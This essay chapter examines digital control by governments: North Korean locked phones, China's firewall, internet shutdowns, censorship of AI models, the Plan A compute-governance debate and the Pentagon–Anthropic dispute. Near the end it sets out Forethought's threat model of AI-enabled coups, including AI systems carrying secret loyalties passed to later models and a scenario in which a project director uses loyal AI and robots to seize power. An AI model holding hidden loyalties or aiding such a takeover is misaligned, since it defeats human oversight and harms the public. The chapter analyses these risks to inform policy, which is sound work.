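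Phones matter more because millions of North Koreans own one. Studies by Martyn Williams, who writes about North Korean technology for the website 38 North, and by Schiess and others describe phones and tablets that open only files digitally signed by the state or created on the same device. The devices also take screenshots of what the owner does, which the owner can see but cannot delete. Williams and Schiess reported in 2022 that a few North Koreans with programming skills had removed these restrictions. Others avoid them by watching films on older players or by using smuggled Chinese phones near the border.

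Such a phone is the closest existing example of the locked consumer hardware discussed earlier, since someone other than its owner decides what software it runs. North Korea can impose these phones because there are few legal alternatives. Grunow and Schiess believed that people without access to another computer would find it extremely hard to disable Red Star's protections.

Isolation cuts ordinary North Koreans off from most of the world's software and knowledge, but their government does not apply the same limits to itself. The FBI blamed North Korean state hackers for the theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. A regime can therefore keep its citizens' computing primitive while using advanced computing to raise money.

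### China's filters and identity checks

China has tried to restrict networks without giving up their economic benefits. Equipment on its international connections, known as the Great Firewall, blocks banned addresses, gives false answers when a computer looks up a banned site, and breaks connections that show signs of forbidden content. Inside the country, the government makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies employ their own censors. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required them to check users' real identities before providing internet access, phone numbers or messaging, so the police can usually identify people who post under false names.

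Many people get through the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. The authorities block many VPNs but tolerate some use by businesses and researchers. Foreign companies have long complained that the firewall slows their work.

Censorship may work even when people can get round it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave free VPN access to some of about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Censorship worked in this case mostly because students had little wish to get round it. But when the researchers also paid students small amounts for a few months to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the payments stopped, and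 their political views changed.

Suddenly blocking a popular service can make people want to evade censorship. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied China's block on Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Many users obtained VPNs to get back to their photographs, and then discovered Twitter, Facebook and banned Wikipedia pages. Gradual restrictions on services that few people use are safer for a government than an abrupt restriction on a popular one.

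Identity checks don't prevent all protest. In November 2022, crowds in several closely watched Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns. Videos spread faster than censors could remove them, and people used VPNs to send copies abroad. Police later tracked down some participants, reportedly using phone location data. The government abandoned most of the lockdown policy in December, though the protests were only one of the pressures on the government.

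### National shutdowns

A government that cannot filter a network well enough can shut it down. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They compile the annual count for Access Now, a digital rights group, and a coalition of more than 366 organisations. Shutdowns affected 28 countries in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*.

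The count covers events ranging from the loss of all connections in a country to a block on a single messaging app, and it includes cuts by rebel groups and foreign armies. Myanmar, a military dictatorship, and India, an elected democracy, accounted for just over half of the total. The recent rise is small enough that better detection might explain some of it. The ranking changes if shutdowns are measured in days. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, found that China spent the most days under a shutdown between 2019 and 2025 because of a single very long case, although Rosson and Anthonio count only two shutdowns there in 2025.

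Conflict was the most common trigger for internet shutdowns in 2025, with 125 cases, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Another 12 concerned elections, and 11 were meant to stop pupils cheating in exams. Iraq alone interrupted its national internet 36 times for exams between May and September. In Togo, the authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months after protests against a new constitution. Governments publicly admitted to only a third of the shutdowns connected with protests.

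The internet shutdowns of late 2025 and early 2026 accompanied some of the worst violence. Tanzania cut internet access nationwide for five days during its October 2025 election, while security forces shot protesters. People filmed what they saw and sent it abroad in small batches. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* notes that election observers condemned such a shutdown for the first time. In January 2026 Uganda cut internet access during an election that gave its president a seventh term. Iran responded to mass protests that month with one of its longest and most complete blackouts. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in Iran and was investigating more than 11,730 further cases.

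Officials usually cut a country off from the internet by ordering a few telephone companies to stop carrying traffic, or by disconnecting the cables that lead abroad. People respond with foreign SIM cards near borders, VPNs when only some services are blocked, and satellite terminals that connect without a local company. Governments have begun to target the terminals too. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 cuts to satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024, including by jamming signals and seizing equipment.

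Shutdowns are costly because banks, shops and hospitals share the network with protesters. When Egypt cut itself off from the internet for five days in January 2011, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct loss at about $90 million. The president, Hosni Mubarak, still resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went into the streets, and gathered in many places instead of one. In September 2025 Nepal, a democracy, blocked 26 social media platforms, and the prime minister resigned within a week, after deadly clashes. These two cases don't show how often shutdowns fail, since a protest that never grew because its organisers could not communicate would attract much less attention.

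### Are AI models harder to censor?

Large AI models might weaken this kind of control. Reason's *Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments*, an article from the early months of ChatGPT, develops a remark by Fang Binxing, a designer of the Great Firewall, that text-generating AI systems pose a challenge to governments. A censor can block a web page about the Tiananmen Square massacre without affecting the rest of the internet, but cannot remove the subject from a language model in the same way, because training spreads information across billions of numbers. According to the article, China would need the best models to compete and would have to accept the forbidden knowledge that came with them. The economist Tyler Cowen added that people might eventually keep a good model on a phone, out of the censor's reach.

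The first part of this forecast has not held up well. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies have built strong models that comply. A company can train its model to refuse certain questions and run a second program that deletes forbidden answers before the user sees them, so it does not need to find every trace of a fact inside the model. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models more than 100 questions about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers.

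Cowen's point about local copies has held up better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which avoided many political subjects. Within weeks the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to discuss them. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, though meant for a different purpose, would therefore remove one of the few ways AI might help people under a censoring government. Filters also remain imperfect, and users can often reach a forbidden subject indirectly, but occasional forbidden answers are not nearly enough to weaken a regime.

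### Does control keep rulers in power?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local governments in China bought noticeably more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. The paper combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras could mislead, because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. Officials cannot control the weather, and some weather makes people more likely to gather outdoors. In areas that had already bought more facial recognition, such weather led to less additional unrest than elsewhere.

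This is good but not conclusive evidence that surveillance suppresses protest. Areas that bought facial recognition also bought better cameras, and may have improved their policing in other ways. Surveillance might also have kept some protests out of the news. The study measures local unrest rather than the survival of the regime, and the Communist Party had governed China for more than 60 years before any of the purchases.

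In China, firms that won a facial recognition contract produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for private customers. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, political control held computing back. China's surveillance market gave its AI industry money and data, so a government may not have to choose between controlling people and advancing its technology.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) examined China's Golden Shield, an earlier police surveillance network. A dictator who does not know who his opponents are has to keep many people content, for instance with schools and roads. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in counties that adopted the Golden Shield with changes in counties that had not yet adopted it. After adoption, arrests of activists and spending on public security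 rose, and the provision of public goods fell. The method assumes that the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is doubtful if the government gave the system first to the counties that worried it most.

Syria's civil war is the clearest example of the choice between watching a network and cutting it off. In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) studied more than 60,000 records of killings by the government between 2013 and 2015. She had people classify some of the killings as targeted at particular individuals or groups, or as untargeted, and trained a computer program to classify the rest. A larger share of the killings was targeted in provinces with better internet access. Gohdes argues that the state learns whom to kill by reading people's communications, and loses this information when it disconnects them. The fighting could also explain some of this pattern,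 since heavy shelling destroys telephone masts and kills indiscriminately, though Gohdes controlled for the fighting and for who held each area.

Only one of the major studies deals directly with regime survival. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright (2020) combined experts' ratings of digital repression with a list of dictatorships. Of 91 that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had significantly higher levels of digital repression on average. The researchers also found that protests became less likely as digital repression increased. Governments that used more digital repression also tortured and killed more of their opponents, so it had not replaced violence.

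A simple comparison of averages can exaggerate the effect, because digital repression became more common over the period. Suppose that every dictatorship started at zero in 2000 and added one point a year on some scale. A regime that fell in 2005 would average 2.5 points, and one that lasted until 2017 would average 8.5, even though both adopted the same tools at the same speed. Comparing regimes within the same year removes this problem, but durable regimes may still buy more control. A government with oil money, a loyal army and a long planning horizon is likely to survive anyway and can also afford better surveillance. Uganda's president, for example, took power in 1986, long before the country had internet access.

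Research since 2020 has not settled whether digital control helps authoritarian regimes last longer. The large counts from 2025 and 2026 record when governments cut connections, but they don't estimate how long those governments would otherwise have lasted. A convincing test would have to follow, for decades, similar regimes that obtained different amounts of control for some reason comparable to the weather in the Chinese study. There is fairly good evidence that digital control makes protest less likely and helps the police find opponents. The evidence that this keeps regimes in power longer is much weaker, and there is no reliable estimate of how much longer.

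### Why the Soviet Union fell and North Korea did not

Mikoyan thought that control of information helped to bring down the Soviet Union. Its leaders gave millions of people a good education but feared the ideas they might develop, a contradiction he considered an important factor in the collapse. Soviet officials sometimes knew less about their own country than foreigners did. Soviet leaders read CIA forecasts of the grain harvest because the agency used satellite photographs and published its findings before the Soviet authorities could inform their superiors.

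The state was also slow to use computers to manage the economy. In 1950 the science editor of a leading Soviet newspaper mocked the idea of processing economic information by computer, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. That hostility faded within a few years, and in the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help plan the economy. The leadership never paid for the full version, partly because ministries did not want to share their data or lose control of their budgets. *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* (Lane, 1990) reports that even under Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, the state still barred private cooperatives from manufacturing copying equipment.

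But the restrictions had existed for decades while the state remained stable, and the Interior Ministry lifted the special rules for photocopiers in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse also followed a fall in oil revenue, the rise of nationalist movements and Gorbachev's reluctance to use large-scale force. Poor computing probably weakened the economy, though nobody can say how much longer the Soviet Union would have lasted with better computers. Given the timing, the restrictions may have preserved the regime until Gorbachev relaxed them, or the harm they caused may have forced him to relax them.

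North Korea is poorer than the Soviet Union was and restricts information more severely, yet the Kim family has ruled it since 1948. Economic damage therefore need not bring down a government that is willing to let its people suffer it. Digital control cannot explain the regime's survival, because its worst crisis, the famine of the 1990s, came years before Red Star 3.0 or the country's modern mobile network. The famine killed hundreds of thousands of people at the very least. The government got through it with older methods, such as neighbourhood informers, travel permits and prison camps, and with food and fuel from abroad. China has continued to support the government, and nuclear weapons discourage an invasion. Marked files and locked phones may have made an already durable regime harder to resist.

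### Foreign rivals

None of these governments controlled the world's computing, and all of them had foreign rivals, so people could often get round the controls by using sources or equipment from abroad. Romanians relied on texts from Paris and on Western radio stations. Chinese VPN users need a computer beyond the firewall, North Koreans watch films that smugglers bring across the border, and satellite terminals depend on a company that the local government does not own. Some methods were purely domestic, like that of the Soviet typists, but they were slow and reached fewer people.

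Foreign rivals also put pressure on the rulers. Soviet leaders could see that Western economies were pulling ahead, and China keeps some channels open because its companies and scientists have to compete. A government that controlled all advanced computing would not face this pressure, and its opponents would have no foreign servers to use. But it would have to supervise a far larger and more varied population than North Korea's 26 million people, and its officials might take bribes, as Moscow's printing staff did.

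Some control of networks already crosses borders. Rosson and Anthonio found that people in seven countries and territories suffered 18 shutdowns in 2025 that came from outside. Most of the places affected were at war or under occupation, but the Central African Republic lost connections because its neighbour Cameroon had cut its own.

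## How powers granted for safety could be turned to other uses

Authoritarian governments usually restrict computing to keep people obedient, so their history cannot show how a control built for safety would change in a democracy. A democratic government that set up a chip register or a remote switch would start with a stated purpose, and courts and voters could hold it to that purpose. Officials could still depart from that purpose in three ways.

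Function creep happens through lawful steps. A legislature that let an agency stop dangerous training runs might later have it police copyright infringement, and then the spread of false rumours, with a majority in favour each time. Deliberate abuse occurs when people who legitimately hold a power use it against its purpose. An official might delay a data centre's licence because its owner donates to the opposition. In a seizure of power, somebody uses control of computing to take or keep an office they have no legal right to hold. Courts and elections can reverse function creep and abuse while they still work, but somebody who seizes power has a strong reason to disable them.

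### How a limited power grows

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA later used this power to collect the records of almost every phone call in the United States, on the theory that some of them might become relevant. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The collection had gone on for years under secret court orders when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed it in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended it.

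The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel cites the phone records in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), an episode of his podcast. He expects officials to stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" in the same way if Congress writes them into an AI law. He would have governments ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without regulating the technology itself. Officials would have less room to stretch such bans, but the bans would do little about a system that becomes dangerous during training, before anybody has used it.

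A power can also grow while the law stays the same. Patel estimates what it would cost to have an AI model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. He assumes that a frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and that a million tokens cost ten cents:

100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.0000001 ≈ $30 billion a year

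If the price of a given level of ability fell tenfold every year, as Patel assumes, the bill would be $30 million after three years. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting the pictures from the cameras' many owners. Patel goes too far in saying that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks or phone companies, because the Supreme Court in 2018 required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. But agencies can buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant, and people have been protected partly because no agency has enough staff to look through it all. A lack of staff would also limit the use of a law that let officials inspect data-centre traffic. The law might seem modest when Congress passed it and become far more intrusive once AI systems could read everything the inspectors collected.

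### The argument over Plan A

In July 2026 Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and once worked for the British government, published nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quoted and answered them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier accepts that concentrated commercial power is bad, but points out that the worst horrors of the past came more often from states than from companies. He argues that taps on data-centre traffic and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would give the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control". The plan's inspections are meant to catch a government that breaks the deal, and they would not prevent a government that complies from using the same equipment against its own people.

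This criticism is valid. The US and Chinese governments would watch each other for hidden chips, but neither would have much reason to object if the other read its own citizens' conversations with AI.

The AI Futures Project replied that governments already have these powers. An American president can take control of a company through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, or wipe out its revenue by placing export controls on its models. The government can also see what is happening inside data centres. The project argued that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would learn what only the US government can find out today.

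The claim about existing powers is too strong. A reader objected in the comments that a government that uses these powers loses political support and may lose in court. A member of the project also conceded that Plan A would increase government involvement in AI, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly. The claim about transparency is better but covers only part of the problem. Published training code would help outsiders discover that a company had built an AI system with a hidden agenda, but it would not show whether officials were searching users' conversations.

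Plan A promises zero data retention for consumers, but according to a critic on the forum LessWrong, its caps would allow only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide to run AI on those terms. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion with none. If every cap were full, about 99.9% of this capacity would carry no privacy promise. The plan has no means of making governments keep these privacy promises that compares with its elaborate arrangements to deter either government from leaving the deal.

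Defenders of the plan replied that the US government can already obtain people's conversations with AI services. One participant pointed out that the government currently has to get them from a company and needs grounds for suspecting wrongdoing. Officials who want the data for an improper reason therefore have to lie to somebody who might refuse. With direct access to the hardware, they would not have to persuade anyone.

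The critic also objected to the ban on new open-weight models, which a medium-sized company can run on servers it controls. Few people use such models for privacy, but the critic compared them to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If many ordinary people use encryption, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and others can switch to it when they need to. A defender answered that companies in different countries would compete to offer private services. The critic expects governments to ban powerful open-weight models anyway, so this loss may occur even without Plan A.

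Another objection was that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments could see and halt each other's computing, but says very little about how they would decide what to forbid. In the scenario, regulators ban a training method after a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. The critic contrasted this with the World Trade Organization, which has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger party does not simply get its way. Without such procedures, either government could threaten the other's chips during an unrelated dispute, and there would be no written rule for judging whether it had exceeded its powers. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design.

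A commenter also argued that for any plan that manages the dangers of AI without concentrating power, there is a similar plan that keeps the controls but drops the protections. One example is Plan A without zero data retention. The people carrying out the original plan would gain from switching, so the commenter concluded that switching would always be rational for them. Plan A's author answered that power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control, some of them democracies, would be far better than one dictator.

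Governments sometimes accept limits they dislike. The Clinton administration, for example, gave up its encryption controls under pressure from exporters, courts and Congress. The protections most at risk are those that the rest of the plan can do without. Zero data retention would be easy to drop, because inspectors could check training runs just as easily if companies stored every conversation. The publication of algorithms is a little more likely to survive, since each government wants to see the others' research, but governments could exchange it privately and leave out the public. Data centres in other countries would be the hardest protection to remove, because a country that had accepted the rules in return for its own share of the computing would have a reason to leave if it lost that share.

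### Are chips like medicines?

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, thinks that talk of a surveillance state is exaggerated. In Astral Codex Ten, he distinguishes the direct burden of a regulation from the harm caused by enforcing it. For example, a ban on cocaine directly stops people from getting cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to no-knock police raids and powerful drug cartels.

Alexander compares the proposed chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Doctors have to fill in more forms and patients sometimes face severe shortages, but the rules have not turned the country into a dystopia. He expects chip rules to be easier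 to enforce, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The percentile estimate draws on three guesses. Alexander's own was a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and that of an AI model, Claude Fable, was from the 60th to the 97th. All three guesses have the burden rising a lot, but they differ on how heavy it is now and how much it would increase.

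The estimate is also a percentile of annoyance, so it measures how much trouble rules cause companies, not what officials could do with the powers they gain. For example, a system that let the police read every conversation with an AI service might be cheap and convenient for the companies that ran it.

The comparison with medicines fits registers, inspections and permits to resell chips, which officials use to track who owns a product and where it is, but it does not fit taps or remote disablement. A pill treats one patient, while an AI chip may handle private conversations, company plans and a political campaign's strategy in the same hour. Reading the chip's traffic is more like wiretapping, and switching it off is more like shutting down a network, so the history of those practices is a better guide to these powers than drug regulation is.

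Even prescription databases have attracted other users. Oregon set up its database for doctors and pharmacists, and state law required the police to get a court order before seeing a patient's records. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration could use its own subpoenas instead, because federal law overrode Oregon's rule. The ruling let a federal agency with a different purpose get records without the privacy protection the state had promised, though this fell well short of tyranny.

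Alexander's other reply is that the surveillance people fear already exists. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders had decided that the threat was not credible enough. Alexander notes that zero data retention would end this kind of monitoring. The case also illustrates the LessWrong participant's point about companies, since a private firm read the messages and decided for itself whether to pass them on. That decision may have been a terrible mistake, but direct government access would have taken it out of the firm's hands.

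### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 partly tested several of these arguments. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably and that existing law was not written with the surveillance that AI makes possible in mind.

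According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

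Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the exclusion under each law in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
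|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main effect | Stops the order to federal agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

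In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the constitution forbids. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth's announcements. The memorandum warned of hidden backdoors, but by the time of the ruling the government had accepted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on military systems. It also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

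Lin also held that the law never gave Hegseth the power to forbid all military contractors from dealing with a company. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global supply chain, and the Pentagon's instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to these findings, officials took a power meant to stop saboteurs and used it against an American supplier in a dispute over contract terms. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

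The government's case rests on that freedom. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in support of the Pentagon that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a military risk even if it intends no harm. Patel condemns the wider punishment but thinks the Pentagon had good reason not to buy. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's satellite internet in any war he considered unjust, and says no army could accept such terms.

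The D.C. Circuit largely agreed with the government. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

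Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

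The dispute supports both sides of the argument over Plan A. As the AI Futures Project would have predicted, officials could threaten a leading AI company without a chip register. But their power was limited. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose other laws, and within about a month a court had temporarily blocked the broadest measures. Existing powers are considerable, but they are slower and less certain than the power to switch off a company's chips would be. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judges had time to intervene before most of that damage occurred, but they might not have had time if an agency could have stopped the company's chips by declining to renew a licence.

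The rulings also suggest that the wording of a safety law matters a great deal. Anthropic's conduct fell outside a law about adversaries but within a law about any person who manipulates a product. The comparison is imperfect, because the judges were different and the narrower law came with a much broader ban. But a chip law that let officials act against anyone who posed a "risk" would resemble the broader law, under which the government won.

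Neither case was about control of compute, and nobody cut off Anthropic's chips. Lin found that the Pentagon had insisted on terms that did not prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance, but she did not find that it had used Claude that way. The dispute is good evidence that officials in an established democracy may turn a security power against a critic, and that courts can undo part of what those officials do, but it is very weak evidence about whether such powers could lead to permanent tyranny.

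### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is weaker evidence that safety powers can be turned to other uses. By Alexander's account, the ban matched its stated purpose and ended when the company promised more safeguards, so it was neither function creep nor abuse.

The ban illustrates how hard it is to check a government's decision to block an AI model. Alexander does not say which legal power the government used or what evidence it had. The AI Futures Project complains that when the executive blocks a model through export controls, the public cannot see how it decided or whether the model was really more dangerous than its competitors. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court that year. Alexander's account does not suggest that this hostility influenced the ban, but an outsider could not rule it out.

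### How AI could make a coup easier

Even when safety powers spread to other uses or are abused, a government's opponents remain in place and have some chance of undoing the damage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to remove that chance. Like 80,000 Hours, Forethought starts from the point that leaders need people willing to carry out their orders. Coups in mature democracies are rare because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In November 1989, East German border guards let crowds through the Berlin Wall instead of shooting at them, and the regime collapsed.

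Simple arithmetic shows why replacing people matters. Suppose that a coup needs *n* people to obey an illegal order, and that each obeys with probability *p*, independently of the others:

P(everyone obeys) = *p*^*n*

If a coup needs 20 people to obey and each has a 90% chance of obeying, the probability that they all do is 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, it rises to 59%. These numbers are made up, and real coups are less predictable than the formula suggests because soldiers watch what others do before deciding. But AI systems that never refused would help a coup whether or not soldiers decided independently, and soldiers who expected the machines to obey would have less reason to resist. A coup also does not need the whole army, since some have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out.

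Forethought describes three ways in which AI could replace human consent:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. If nobody settles what a robot should do when an order breaks the law, it may obey. War or the threat of war would make people less careful about such details.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the army. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, although in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover.
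- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

Compute matters most for exclusive access, because it determines how many copies of an AI system a group can run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company might run between 1 and 10 billion copies, equivalent to 5–50 billion workers because each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate assumes that AI systems will by then need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, which is far from certain. But whatever the systems' efficiency, a group with ten times as many chips as its rivals can run ten times as many copies of the same model. Publishing algorithms, as Plan A requires, would therefore not be enough to prevent a coup unless the chips were also spread widely.

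Government control of computing could concentrate chips in a single project. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development and its compute under one project in 2030, for national security. The project's director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a hidden loyalty to him into later systems, which the army deploys. When the president moves towards war, the director has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The danger in this scenario comes from putting all frontier development and compute into one project under one director, which a register of chips owned by many companies would not do.

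Remote disablement would add another danger, because whoever controlled the switch during a coup could stop everyone else's AI systems. Government monitoring of compute could lower the risk of a coup. A company head would find it harder to secretly train a loyal AI system, or divert a large share of the company's compute to a private project, if outsiders could see how the company used its chips. Forethought recommends that companies share this information, and that governments avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

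A coup using AI would require systems much more capable than those of 2025. Openly or secretly loyal systems would also have to be widely deployed in the army or government, although exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous even without such deployment. Armies would test these systems before trusting them with weapons, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve. No such coup has ever happened, so the case for this risk rests on arguments about future AI.

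The Anthropic dispute nevertheless bears on Forethought's proposal that military AI systems should sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal, which is meant to keep the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide. The D.C. Circuit has now accepted that restrictions a supplier trains into its model can be grounds for excluding that supplier. Hegseth demanded the use of Claude only for lawful purposes, so a system that refused only illegal orders might satisfy him. But in an attempted coup, the two sides usually disagree about whether the orders are legal.

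## How control of computing could make a regime permanent

A group that seized a government with the help of AI could do terrible harm, but most of humanity's potential would survive if the new regime fell after thirty years. For the loss to be permanent, the regime would have to dominate the world and then survive everything that has ended past tyrannies.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian regimes end. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not stay totalitarian for long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime within thirteen years of his taking power. In the Soviet Union and China, the turning point was the leader's death. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev,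 released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and China gradually became a more ordinary dictatorship.

Caplan thinks the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao could all have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions of their people starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, totalitarian rule ended because new leaders would no longer accept the loss of life and wealth it caused. Free countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. Caplan draws on very few cases,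 and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation.

Other regimes fell to crowds, as Romania's did in 1989, or to plotters. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016. They most often ended through coups or through changes that their rulers guided. Both usually begin among people who already have some power, so rulers who wanted their regime to last for ever would have to worry about its members at least as much as about the public.

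### How long autocracies last

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) traced 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders come from. Iran's monarchy and the Islamic Republic that replaced it in 1979 therefore count as two regimes, but the succession from Ruhollah Khomeini to Ali Khamenei took place within the second.

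The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for regimes run by the army or built around one man was only eight. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended more than 80% of the one-man regimes that fell. Leaders of one-man regimes had good reason to resist, because 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office.

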